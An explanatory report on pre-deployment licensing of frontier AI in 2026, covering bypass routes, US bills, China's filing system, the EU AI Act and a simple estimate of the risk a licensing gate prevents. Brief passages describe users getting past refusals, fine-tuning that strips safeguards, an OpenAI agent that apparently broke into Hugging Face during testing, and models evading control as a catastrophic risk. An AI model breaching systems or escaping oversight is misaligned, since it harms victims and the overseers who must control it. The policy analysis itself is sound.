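# Pre-deployment licensing of frontier AI: does it work when developers or users can bypass it?

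## What a licensing gate is and how it can be bypassed

A licensing gate is a rule that an activity may not begin until an authority has approved it. Airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks commonly work under such rules. Proposed gates for AI would require a developer to get permission before training, using or releasing a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Bypass means that a developer or user gets the benefit of a model without passing the gate, lawfully or not.

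Most other forms of regulation act later than a licensing gate. Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. A disclosure rule requires the developer to publish test results or safety plans but lets it decide whether to release the model. Fines come after someone has found a breach. In the United States, the lighter forms have had the most success becoming law so far. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey of legislation up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice passed into law.

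The argument for requiring permission before deployment is that some harm could be impossible to repair. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) attributes support for licensing to a worry that advanced AI could do severe damage before a rule such as liability had any effect. A 2026 Common Dreams opinion piece, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, makes the same argument from company law. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds all rely on money to make up for damage afterwards, which it cannot do after a catastrophe.

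A licensing gate also requires the developer to act first, by obtaining a licence before release. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, has published a framework with several enforcement options. Under one, an agency could fine a developer or bar it from deploying further models, but only after finding a listed violation, such as a missing risk report or an independent finding of significant catastrophic risk. The developer could release models in the meantime. Under a licensing gate, releasing a model without a licence is itself the offence, so the authority need not prove that the model is dangerous, though it must still discover the release.

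### Tests joined to a veto

Many proposals go beyond a simple permit to approval regulation, the system used for new medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define this as a system in which the regulator requires a firm to run tests before a later activity, such as selling a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether all or part of that activity may go ahead. *Certified Safe* (2024) bases its template for AI on the similar process for aircraft. A manufacturer brings a design to the US Federal Aviation Administration, the two work out ground and flight tests, and the agency permits production once the results show that the design meets the regulations.

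Either power can exist alone. A 2023 US executive order, for example, required some developers to report test results to the government but not to get its approval. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the two powers reinforce each other. A regulator that needs particular results to make its decision has grounds to prescribe how firms run the tests and to check that they comply. Firms test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator probably sets a higher bar for release than they would set themselves. A firm with more products on the way also has a reason to keep the regulator's good opinion, but this does little to restrain a developer that plans only one release.

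If a government can veto a release but has not settled what tests a model must pass, developers cannot prepare, and the open-ended wait makes bypassing the gate more attractive. In June 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the US government had in effect begun to pre-approve frontier models, and that nobody, including officials, knew what a developer had to show. He expected the government to refuse every request for general release until a standard existed.

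### Where a licence can apply

A model starts as a large structure of random numbers, which training adjusts by running the model over huge amounts of data. The adjusted numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP); 10^26 FLOP is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Many proposals use training compute as the trigger, the test that decides whether a model needs a licence, because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

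The finished weights amount to a single computer file. *Certified Safe* points out that anyone who copies the file is in the same position as if they had spent hundreds of millions of dollars training the model. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and let customers send requests to the model (hosted release), or publish the file so that anyone can download, run and change the model (open-weight release).

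A licence can apply at any of five points.

| Point | What a licence there could prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of chips | A large computing site with poor security, or one unknown to the authority | Chips that a developer already owns or rents elsewhere |
| Training | The creation of a model that its developer cannot protect from theft | Abilities that nobody foresaw when training began |
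| Internal use | Harm from a developer's own use of an unreleased model | Use that the developer conceals |
| Hosted release | Public access to a model that failed its tests | Theft and internal use before release |
| Release of weights | Permanent spread of a dangerous model | Equivalent models that others publish |

The main difference between hosting a model and releasing its weights is that a provider can withdraw a hosted model after a mistake, but no one can retrieve weights that strangers have copied. Inspectors can sometimes retrieve a physical product. *Certified Safe* recounts how, in 1937, the US Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find a poisonous medicine. They recovered the remaining 234 gallons, though more than 100 people died.

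A regime can combine several of these points. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model there and a third to offer it to customers. *Certified Safe* describes the middle of such a process in more detail. Before training, the developer would submit the model's specification, a timetable, estimates of how the model's abilities will grow, and proof of agreed security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for deployment, and the developer would plan an experiment for each. If the experiments succeeded, the regulator would issue a document stating the conditions of lawful deployment.

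A cheaper design, which Smith also mentions, requires a single licence at deployment, with conditions on how the developer trained the model. Its weakness is that a developer can avoid those conditions by never applying to deploy.

### The 2023 case for licensing

Much of the later debate starts from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks. They did not think that the models of the time posed severe risks to public safety, and they warned that licensing such models could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. Their argument was about future models and had three parts.

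Dangerous abilities are hard to foresee. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or unscrambling words, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. People also keep finding abilities after release. For instance, users learned that asking a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems.

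Released models are hard to control. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get past the refusals. Developers often cannot tell which requests are harmful, because the same persuasive text may be used in a company's staff newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

Models can also leak or be partly copied. When Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them publicly within about a week, against the terms of access. A month later, a Stanford team trained LLaMA further on sample answers from an OpenAI model, for less than $600, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and it passes on part of the first model's ability without access to its weights. The Stanford copy, Alpaca, fell short of the original, as Anderljung and colleagues noted.

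The spread of models after release is an awkward argument for a licensing gate. It is a reason to stop a model before release, but it is also how people will bypass the gate if a comparable model is released elsewhere.

The paper treated a licence to deploy as the more familiar option but already said it "may be inadequate" alone. Thieves or insiders can take a model before release. Developers also use models internally and test them on small groups first, which blurs the line between development and deployment. And a developer may never intend to release a model widely, and instead use it to produce inventions to sell. Internal use has become more important since. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a 2026 investigation of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR and relays the observation that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful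 than those available to the public.

Opinion among developers has moved too. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends disclosure as the right policy for 2023 and 2024, when the exact form of the risks was unclear. He now wants compulsory third-party tests and a government power to block release, and his main evidence is the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The blocking power would cover deployment, but for internal use Anthropic's framework relies chiefly on risk reports, so the gap that Anderljung and colleagues pointed to in 2023 would stay largely open.

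### The routes around a gate

The simplest way to bypass a licensing gate is to build a model that doesn't meet the criteria for needing a license. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 FLOP of training compute as a level that perhaps no model had reached by 2023. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than that to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on a Chinese technology news site. A licensing rule with a 10^26 FLOP threshold would not have covered those models, though nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to stay below a threshold.

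A developer that needs a licence might finish training a model and let its own engineers use it without ever applying. *Certified Safe* lists this kind of unsanctioned deployment first among the problems of implementing approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell are somewhat more hopeful about detecting unlicensed training, because a very large run needs a data centre, and the company renting out the chips may notice it. This check weakens as training gets cheaper and more laboratories can afford it.

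Developers can bypass a licensing gate by moving their work to a country without one. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that lower regulatory costs could attract laboratories and data centres from abroad, but they do not measure this effect. One response is to make approval a condition of sale. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that frontier models from any country should eventually have to pass tests by a US-backed body before deployment in the US market. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that he did not explain how such a body would compel Chinese developers to submit their models. A sales condition puts pressure on companies that want American customers, but much less on a developer that posts its weights online for free.

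Users can also bypass a gate that restricts who may use a model by going through an intermediary. On 12 June 2026, the White House ordered that no foreign national, inside or outside the United States, should use Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. A relay service, meaning a firm with a permitted account, could have passed on requests from customers abroad and sent back the answers. The provider sees only the permitted account unless its identity checks reach the people behind it. Anthropic paused both models for everyone, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported. A total pause leaves a relay nothing to pass on, but it also cuts off every user the order would have allowed.

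The last route is to substitute another model that serves the purpose well enough. Someone turned away by a licensed service can download an open-weight model instead. If that model also refuses, further training can remove its safeguards with very little computing power, according to evidence cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Whether the gate has achieved anything in such a case depends on how much worse the substitute is than the licensed model.

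### Avoidance and evasion

Some of these routes are evasion, which breaks a rule, and others are avoidance, which follows the letter of a rule while escaping its purpose. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, looked for ways to avoid the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. They counted a manoeuvre only if it complied with the text, ran against the law's purpose and paid off financially. They cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs, while fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A firm facing these costs and fines has good reason to look for a lawful way around the requirements. Because the law was new when they wrote, their examples are mostly hypothetical, with precedents from other industries.

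Evasion and lawful avoidance need different remedies. To deal with evasion, an authority needs ways to detect it, such as inspections, whistleblowers and records of who is using large numbers of chips, and fines that exceed the gain. These measures don't work against a developer whose model falls below the licensing threshold or a user who downloads a lawful substitute, because neither has committed an offence. Legislators have to change the rule to cover such cases, or accept the gap and reduce the harm by other means. Relocating may be evasion or lawful avoidance, depending on whether the law covers models that a developer builds abroad and offers in the home market. Internal use also depends on how the law is written. A developer can legally run an unlicensed model inside the company for years if only release requires a licence. If internal use requires one too, this becomes an offence,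 and the authority has to find a way to detect it.

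## The gates in force or proposed in 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal law in the United States requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. The government runs a voluntary review, and members of Congress have written several bills that would create compulsory reviews or shutdown powers. None of the bills had become law by late November, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a summary from the law firm Baker McKenzie. China requires a security assessment and a filing for many AI services offered to the public. The European Union places duties on developers of general-purpose models but does not make them wait for approval.

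Of the eight rules in the table, only the American AI Security Act and China's filing system require an authority to make a decision about the model before it is released.

| Rule and status | Who it covers | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Sanction | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2 June (in force, voluntary) | Developers that choose to take part | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify; nobody has a formal veto | Up to 30 days of access | None | Developers that decline; dangers other than hacking |
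| American AI Security Act (House bill) | Developers of covered foundation models | First release, or release after a substantial change | NSA | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 | No release until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations | Use inside the company before release |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill) | Developers of advanced AI systems | More than 10^26 FLOP | Department of Energy runs the tests | Programme opens within 90 days of enactment | At least $1 million a day | Models that do badly in the tests |
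| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July text) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Orders last 45 days, then 90, renewable | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison | Smaller harms; models under the threshold |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing and earned $500 million in the prior year | A serious incident | Department of Homeland Security | Companies report within 15 days | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | Incidents during structured tests; systems not offered to others |
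| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | The largest developers | Near-term risk of mass harm | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Evaluators report within 72 hours | Court order halting the model | Harm outside three listed causes |
| China's filing system (in force) | Providers of generative AI to the mainland public | A service that could sway or mobilise the public | Cyberspace Administration of China | 30 working days for a complete algorithm filing | Suspension of the service | Research, internal use and service to foreigners only |
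| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | Providers on the EU market | Stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP | European Commission, without prior approval | Notice within two weeks | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Models still in research and development |

### The voluntary US review

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's order of 2 June, directs agencies to build classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Because the tests are classified, a developer may have to ask the government whether its model qualifies.

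The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers by 1 August, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer can also help the government choose those partners. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does, so the total wait could be much longer than a month.

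A draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days for the review, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order expressly rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, as the law firm Skadden noted in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). On the day of the signing, Representative Josh Gottheimer complained in the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the voluntary approach "lacks real teeth". But the licensing clause does not cancel powers that the government holds under other laws, and ten days after the signing the White House cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models.

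Under the voluntary approach, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, at the government's request. The government cleared it for a broad launch in July, before the agencies' 1 August deadline for designing the framework.

OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 without clearance and committed no offence under the order, so in law this was not a licensing gate. But the company held back the broad launch until officials agreed, which is what a gate is meant to achieve. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". Dean Ball had made much the same point in June, arguing that the government was already pre-approving models.

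OpenAI's reason for waiting is less clear. It may have feared what the government could do with its other powers, or it may have judged that a cautious launch was good for business. One case is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. A better test would be to look at what happened to a developer that refused.

If fear is the reason, the pressure falls mainly on companies with business in the United States, as it would under Hassabis's proposed condition of sale. An informal gate therefore probably works best on the developers least likely to bypass a formal one. It also gives them less protection than a statutory review, which would provide a deadline, a standard and perhaps a right of appeal. A developer that receives an informal request can rely only on its relationship with the officials who made it.

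On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page accord on safety policies, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president called the approach "self-policing". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States notes that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt the controls. The official says a government lawyer would strike both words from a binding agreement because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The only firm promise was to meet regularly and set standards.

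Hashim and colleagues report that by early December the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials set up in October, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. About two months earlier, this had been only a voluntary promise.

### Bills that require a review before release

Gottheimer responded to the June order with the American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the rules, and developers would give the NSA access to each covered model and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. They would do this before the model's first release and before deploying it after any substantial modification. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks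 or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying. If the government failed to finish the process in time, the developer could deploy anyway.

That last provision addresses the worry that officials might block a model by never deciding. It also makes the strength of the gate depend on staffing. If several laboratories submitted models in the same month, an overstretched agency might have to let some through unexamined. The Commerce Department's rules would also need to settle when the 30 days begin. If they begin when the developer first grants access, a developer could use up the review period by supplying documents slowly. If they begin only when the agency accepts a submission as complete, the agency could delay the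 start.

Gottheimer wants the government to do the testing because he thinks outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it. When he announced the bill in September, he said it was not about "stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would run a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as code, training data and weights on request. A developer that deployed a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

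A developer would have to participate in testing before releasing a system, but the bill would still let it release the system after an alarming report. In terms of Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation, the government could require tests but not veto a release. The bill leaves any veto to a permanent oversight system, which the department would later propose to Congress.

Two proposals from late 2026 do include a veto. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve an advanced model before release. Hashim and colleagues, who compare the two proposals, note that the Act would rely on independent verification organisations for testing.

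The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before both internal and external deployment, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Where AI systems help build their successors, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require the company to set limits on how fast its models' abilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in the work. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

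Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing the company as well as the model. Under her National AI Charter Act, a framework not yet introduced as a bill, only Congress could authorise an AI company valued at $1 billion or more to do business. Smaller companies would need a charter from a new federal authority. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that the framework does not define "AI company". Without a definition, it is unclear which businesses would need a charter, or how easily a business could reorganise to avoid being classed as an AI company.

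### Powers to stop a model

The other main proposals let a developer release a model without approval but give the government a way to stop it. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026.

One part of the July text would create a register of developers that resembles a licensing scheme. A "large frontier developer" could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without paying a fee and having a current disclosure statement on file. The penalty for failing to file would be $10,000 a day. However, the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and the government could not use it to reject a model. The register would be useful mainly because the authority would know which developers to watch.

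To count as a large developer, a company and its affiliates must have had revenues above $50 million and also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and used its model only internally would therefore not have to register, however much it spent. Anthropic's framework requires either high revenue or high spending, so it would cover such a laboratory if its models were large enough.

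A developer covered by the FRONTIER Act would publish a report on each new model before or at release, so the report would not delay the release. The largest developers, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending over three years, would also have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation. It would assess their handling of catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, at least every six months. The verifier could recommend changes but not veto a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

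The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. This power would apply to every developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP, including those too small to be required to register. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model evading control, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

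An order would proceed in stages:

- The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
- The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and must show adequate evidence for the order.
- A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only after making a new finding on the facts at that time.

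Courts could review a final order, but they could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional one. An order would also cover modified versions of the model, so a developer could not avoid it by fine-tuning the suspended model and renaming it. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would extend to later models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs.

Anthropic's draft bill, which the company has shared with members of Congress, uses almost the same measure of harm but leaves the decision to a federal judge. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge in Washington, D.C., to stop a model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and report an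 imminent risk within 72 hours.

The FRONTIER Act lets one official stop a model at once, so it would be faster if a model were already causing damage. But a mistaken or political order could keep a model offline for weeks before a court considered the evidence. Anthropic's draft offers more protection against misuse of this power, but a model would keep running while the department prepared its case and the judge considered it.

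Both proposals would also limit the informal gate. Anthropic's draft bars every other federal agency from suspending a model. The July FRONTIER text makes its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could arguably still restrict a model on a different ground, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

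The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. Companies would have to report serious incidents and build the technical means to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

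The bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would probably not have covered that breach, which began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. It covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and only systems that the company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

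The revenue test could also leave out new models, because it requires an operator to have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If regulators treated each new model as a separate system, no model would meet the test at launch, when its abilities are least understood. They could avoid this by counting a company's successive models as one system.

### Prospects in Congress

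The American AI Security Act is with the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, and the AI Kill Switch Act is with the Homeland Security Committee. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu wants his bill passed before then.

The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But the president is a Republican and can veto what Congress passes. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

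Trahan has produced a revision of the FRONTIER Act that Obernolte has not formally joined. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. The revision would override only weaker state laws. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, as Lau and colleagues report.

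State frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer that publishes the required documents can release its model without a state's approval.

### China's filing system

China's compulsory system has been in force since August 2023. Its main text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies. Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which can cover most public chatbots. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

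The measures refer to a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which lets a provider file within ten working days after a service starts, but regulators have expected providers of large models to complete a separate, more demanding filing before opening to the public. A provider submits its materials to the CAC's local office, which examines them and passes them to the national office. A service that has not completed this process risks suspension, so in practice the filing works much like a licence.

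A technical standard from 2024 describes the assessment. The provider compiles at least 2,000 test questions and samples 1,000 or more of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it should refuse. To discourage blanket refusals, the standard limits refusals of legitimate questions to 5%. Much of the list of forbidden content concerns politics and social order, so a model could pass and still have the hacking abilities that worry the US government.

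The CAC counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024, 238 of which had completed the process that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Many services therefore pass the gate, but these counts do not show how strict it is, because the CAC does not publish the services it turned away or the providers that gave up.

Article 2 of the measures exempts companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model, use it internally and sell access abroad without completing this filing. The provider of an app that calls a model someone else has already filed only has to register with the local office and display the model's name and filing number. The measures also allow the CAC to have other agencies block access to foreign services that break the rules.

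### Why the EU AI Act is not a licence

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-weight models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate it, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

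The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. This is the closest the rules come to a license application, but the provider can put the model on the market without waiting for the Commission to reply, and it carries out the required evaluations itself.

The Commission's powers apply later. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating a model and fining the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The larger fines of up to 7% that Yew and colleagues cite are for practices the Act bans. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though this would come too late for an open-weight model.

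Other parts of the Act do require an outside body to assess certain high-risk products, such as some biometric systems, before they are sold. Those rules depend on the purpose of the finished system, so a general-purpose model does not need such an assessment merely because it is powerful.

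## How to measure a gate that can be bypassed

Current and proposed rules have different aims. Schiff's MONITOR Act would let a regulator prevent a release, while the executive order of 2 June mainly informs the government and gives chosen partners early access. Bypass damages some aims more than others, so anyone judging a gate needs to know which aim it serves.

Preventing a release is the easiest aim to defeat. If the worry is that anyone could run the model, refusing a license fails once its weights leak or someone publishes an equally capable model elsewhere. Delaying misuse is easier to achieve, because a gate that keeps a capability from criminals for a year has prevented a year of misuse, even if they obtain it later.

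Giving defenders a month's head start achieves nothing if software makers fix no flaws that month. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) criticises developers for often deciding who gets access based on possible misuse, without systematically checking whether defenders could safely adopt the capability. Bypassing by users does the least damage to the aim of informing the government, because officials keep what they learned from testing a model even if someone later reaches it through a relay service. If a developer never submits the model, officials miss what they would have learned from testing it.

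The same restriction can do badly on one aim and well on another. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US organisations early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) says that by 30 April the UK AI Security Institute had reported that a second developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos. Withholding Mythos therefore limited that level of skill to one developer for about three weeks at most. Yet *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that Glasswing's members more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese technology firms without access.

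### A simple estimate

For a gate meant to prevent harm, a rough estimate needs four numbers:

Risk prevented = coverage × compliance × review success × (1 − displacement)

Coverage is the share of total risk that comes from models the trigger catches. Compliance is the share of that risk that comes from developers who apply for a licence and obey it. Review success is the chance that the review stops a dangerous model or gets it repaired. Displacement is the share of prevented activity that moves to an unlicensed model or to a place without licensing.

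Suppose, using invented numbers, that the trigger covers 80% of the risk, compliance is 90% and the review works 70% of the time. The gate then prevents 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.50, or half of the risk. If 30% of the prevented activity moves to an equally good substitute, the gate prevents only 35% of the risk. A gate that does fairly well on every measure can therefore still leave about two-thirds of the risk in place.

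Air-pollution officials have long used a similar calculation. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Emissions Inventory Guidance for Implementation of Ozone and Particulate Matter* (2017) defines measures of how well a control works, how much of the activity it covers, and how far real conditions fall short of ideal ones.

The agency's experience shows the danger of guessing these numbers. Until 1987, officials assumed that rules for large plants worked perfectly, and they significantly underestimated emissions. The EPA then told them to assume 80% effectiveness. Betterton and Bunn's *How A State Agency Accounts For Underestimating Base-Year Point Source Emissions* gives the example of a plant with a 99.5% efficient filter. Under the new assumption, its efficiency on paper fell to 79.6%, and its estimated emissions rose from 1 ton a year to 40.8. South Carolina, where Betterton and Bunn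 worked, instead asked each plant how often its equipment had failed.

A designer can also use the estimate to decide where to spend effort. The table shows the effect of improving the figures above by ten percentage points, one at a time.

| Change | Risk prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 35.3% |
| Coverage rises from 80% to 90% | 39.7% |
| Compliance rises from 90% to 100% | 39.2% |
| Review success rises from 70% to 80% | 40.3% |
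| Displacement falls from 30% to 20% | 40.3% |

Because the factors multiply, the same improvement helps most where performance is worst. Here those areas are the review and displacement, though the differences are small and the cost of each improvement could easily matter more. The differences grow when displacement is severe. If 80% of the prevented activity moved elsewhere, the gate would prevent only 10% of the risk, and a flawless review would raise that to 14%. A designer should therefore roughly estimate displacement, which researchers have measured in other markets, before paying for a more elaborate review.

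A government that only wants information can leave out the last two factors. With the same figures, it would learn about models responsible for 72% of the risk.

### Where the estimate misleads

The estimate should use the share of risk that compliant developers account for, rather than the share of developers that comply. EPA describes a compliance rate as a binary measure, in which each facility is either in or out of compliance. If nine of ten AI developers obey a licensing rule, the compliance rate is 90%. But if the tenth accounts for 40% of the risk, the rule covers only 60% of it, and the gate prevents 24% of the risk instead of 35%. Compliance rates probably tend to overstate the risk covered, since a developer that expects to fail a review has the most reason to avoid it.

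Displacement can also change suddenly. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that if just one developer releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious users can switch to it. An annual average of 30% might therefore come from eight months with almost no displacement and four in which nearly everyone switched, and an authority that looked only at the average would not notice that its gate had stopped working.

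Whether a model is an equal substitute depends on the task. In tests by the security company Semgrep, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 39% at detecting one common kind of access-control flaw, compared with 37% for the best Claude model tested. But Semgrep's co-founder said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open-weight model came close to Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks.

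Weighting each substitute by how useful it is for causing harm can account for this. If 30% of users switch to a model that is half as useful for causing harm, displacement is 15% and the gate prevents 43% of the risk. The weighting can also raise displacement, because a user who moves from a monitored service to a private copy of a model may be able to do more damage than before.

The baseline also matters. Analysts often judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which each model adds a little risk until the total is unacceptable, though no single release looks dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that badly safeguarded models are already widespread, so comparing a new model with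 all of them is a poor test. An authority can avoid this gradual buildup by also setting a fixed limit on total risk. Measuring displacement is still useful under such a limit because it shows whether refusing a particular model would reduce the total.

Most importantly, the estimate leaves out people who would have used the model to protect themselves and others. It treats everyone who loses access as a source of risk, but a gate delays these people too, and they may be less able to bypass it than people who would cause harm.

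### Who waits longer for a substitute

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem mathematically and compares four ways of releasing a model. The developer can keep it under controlled access, give it to selected defenders first and publish the weights later, publish the weights at once with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions. A licence could impose any of the first three.

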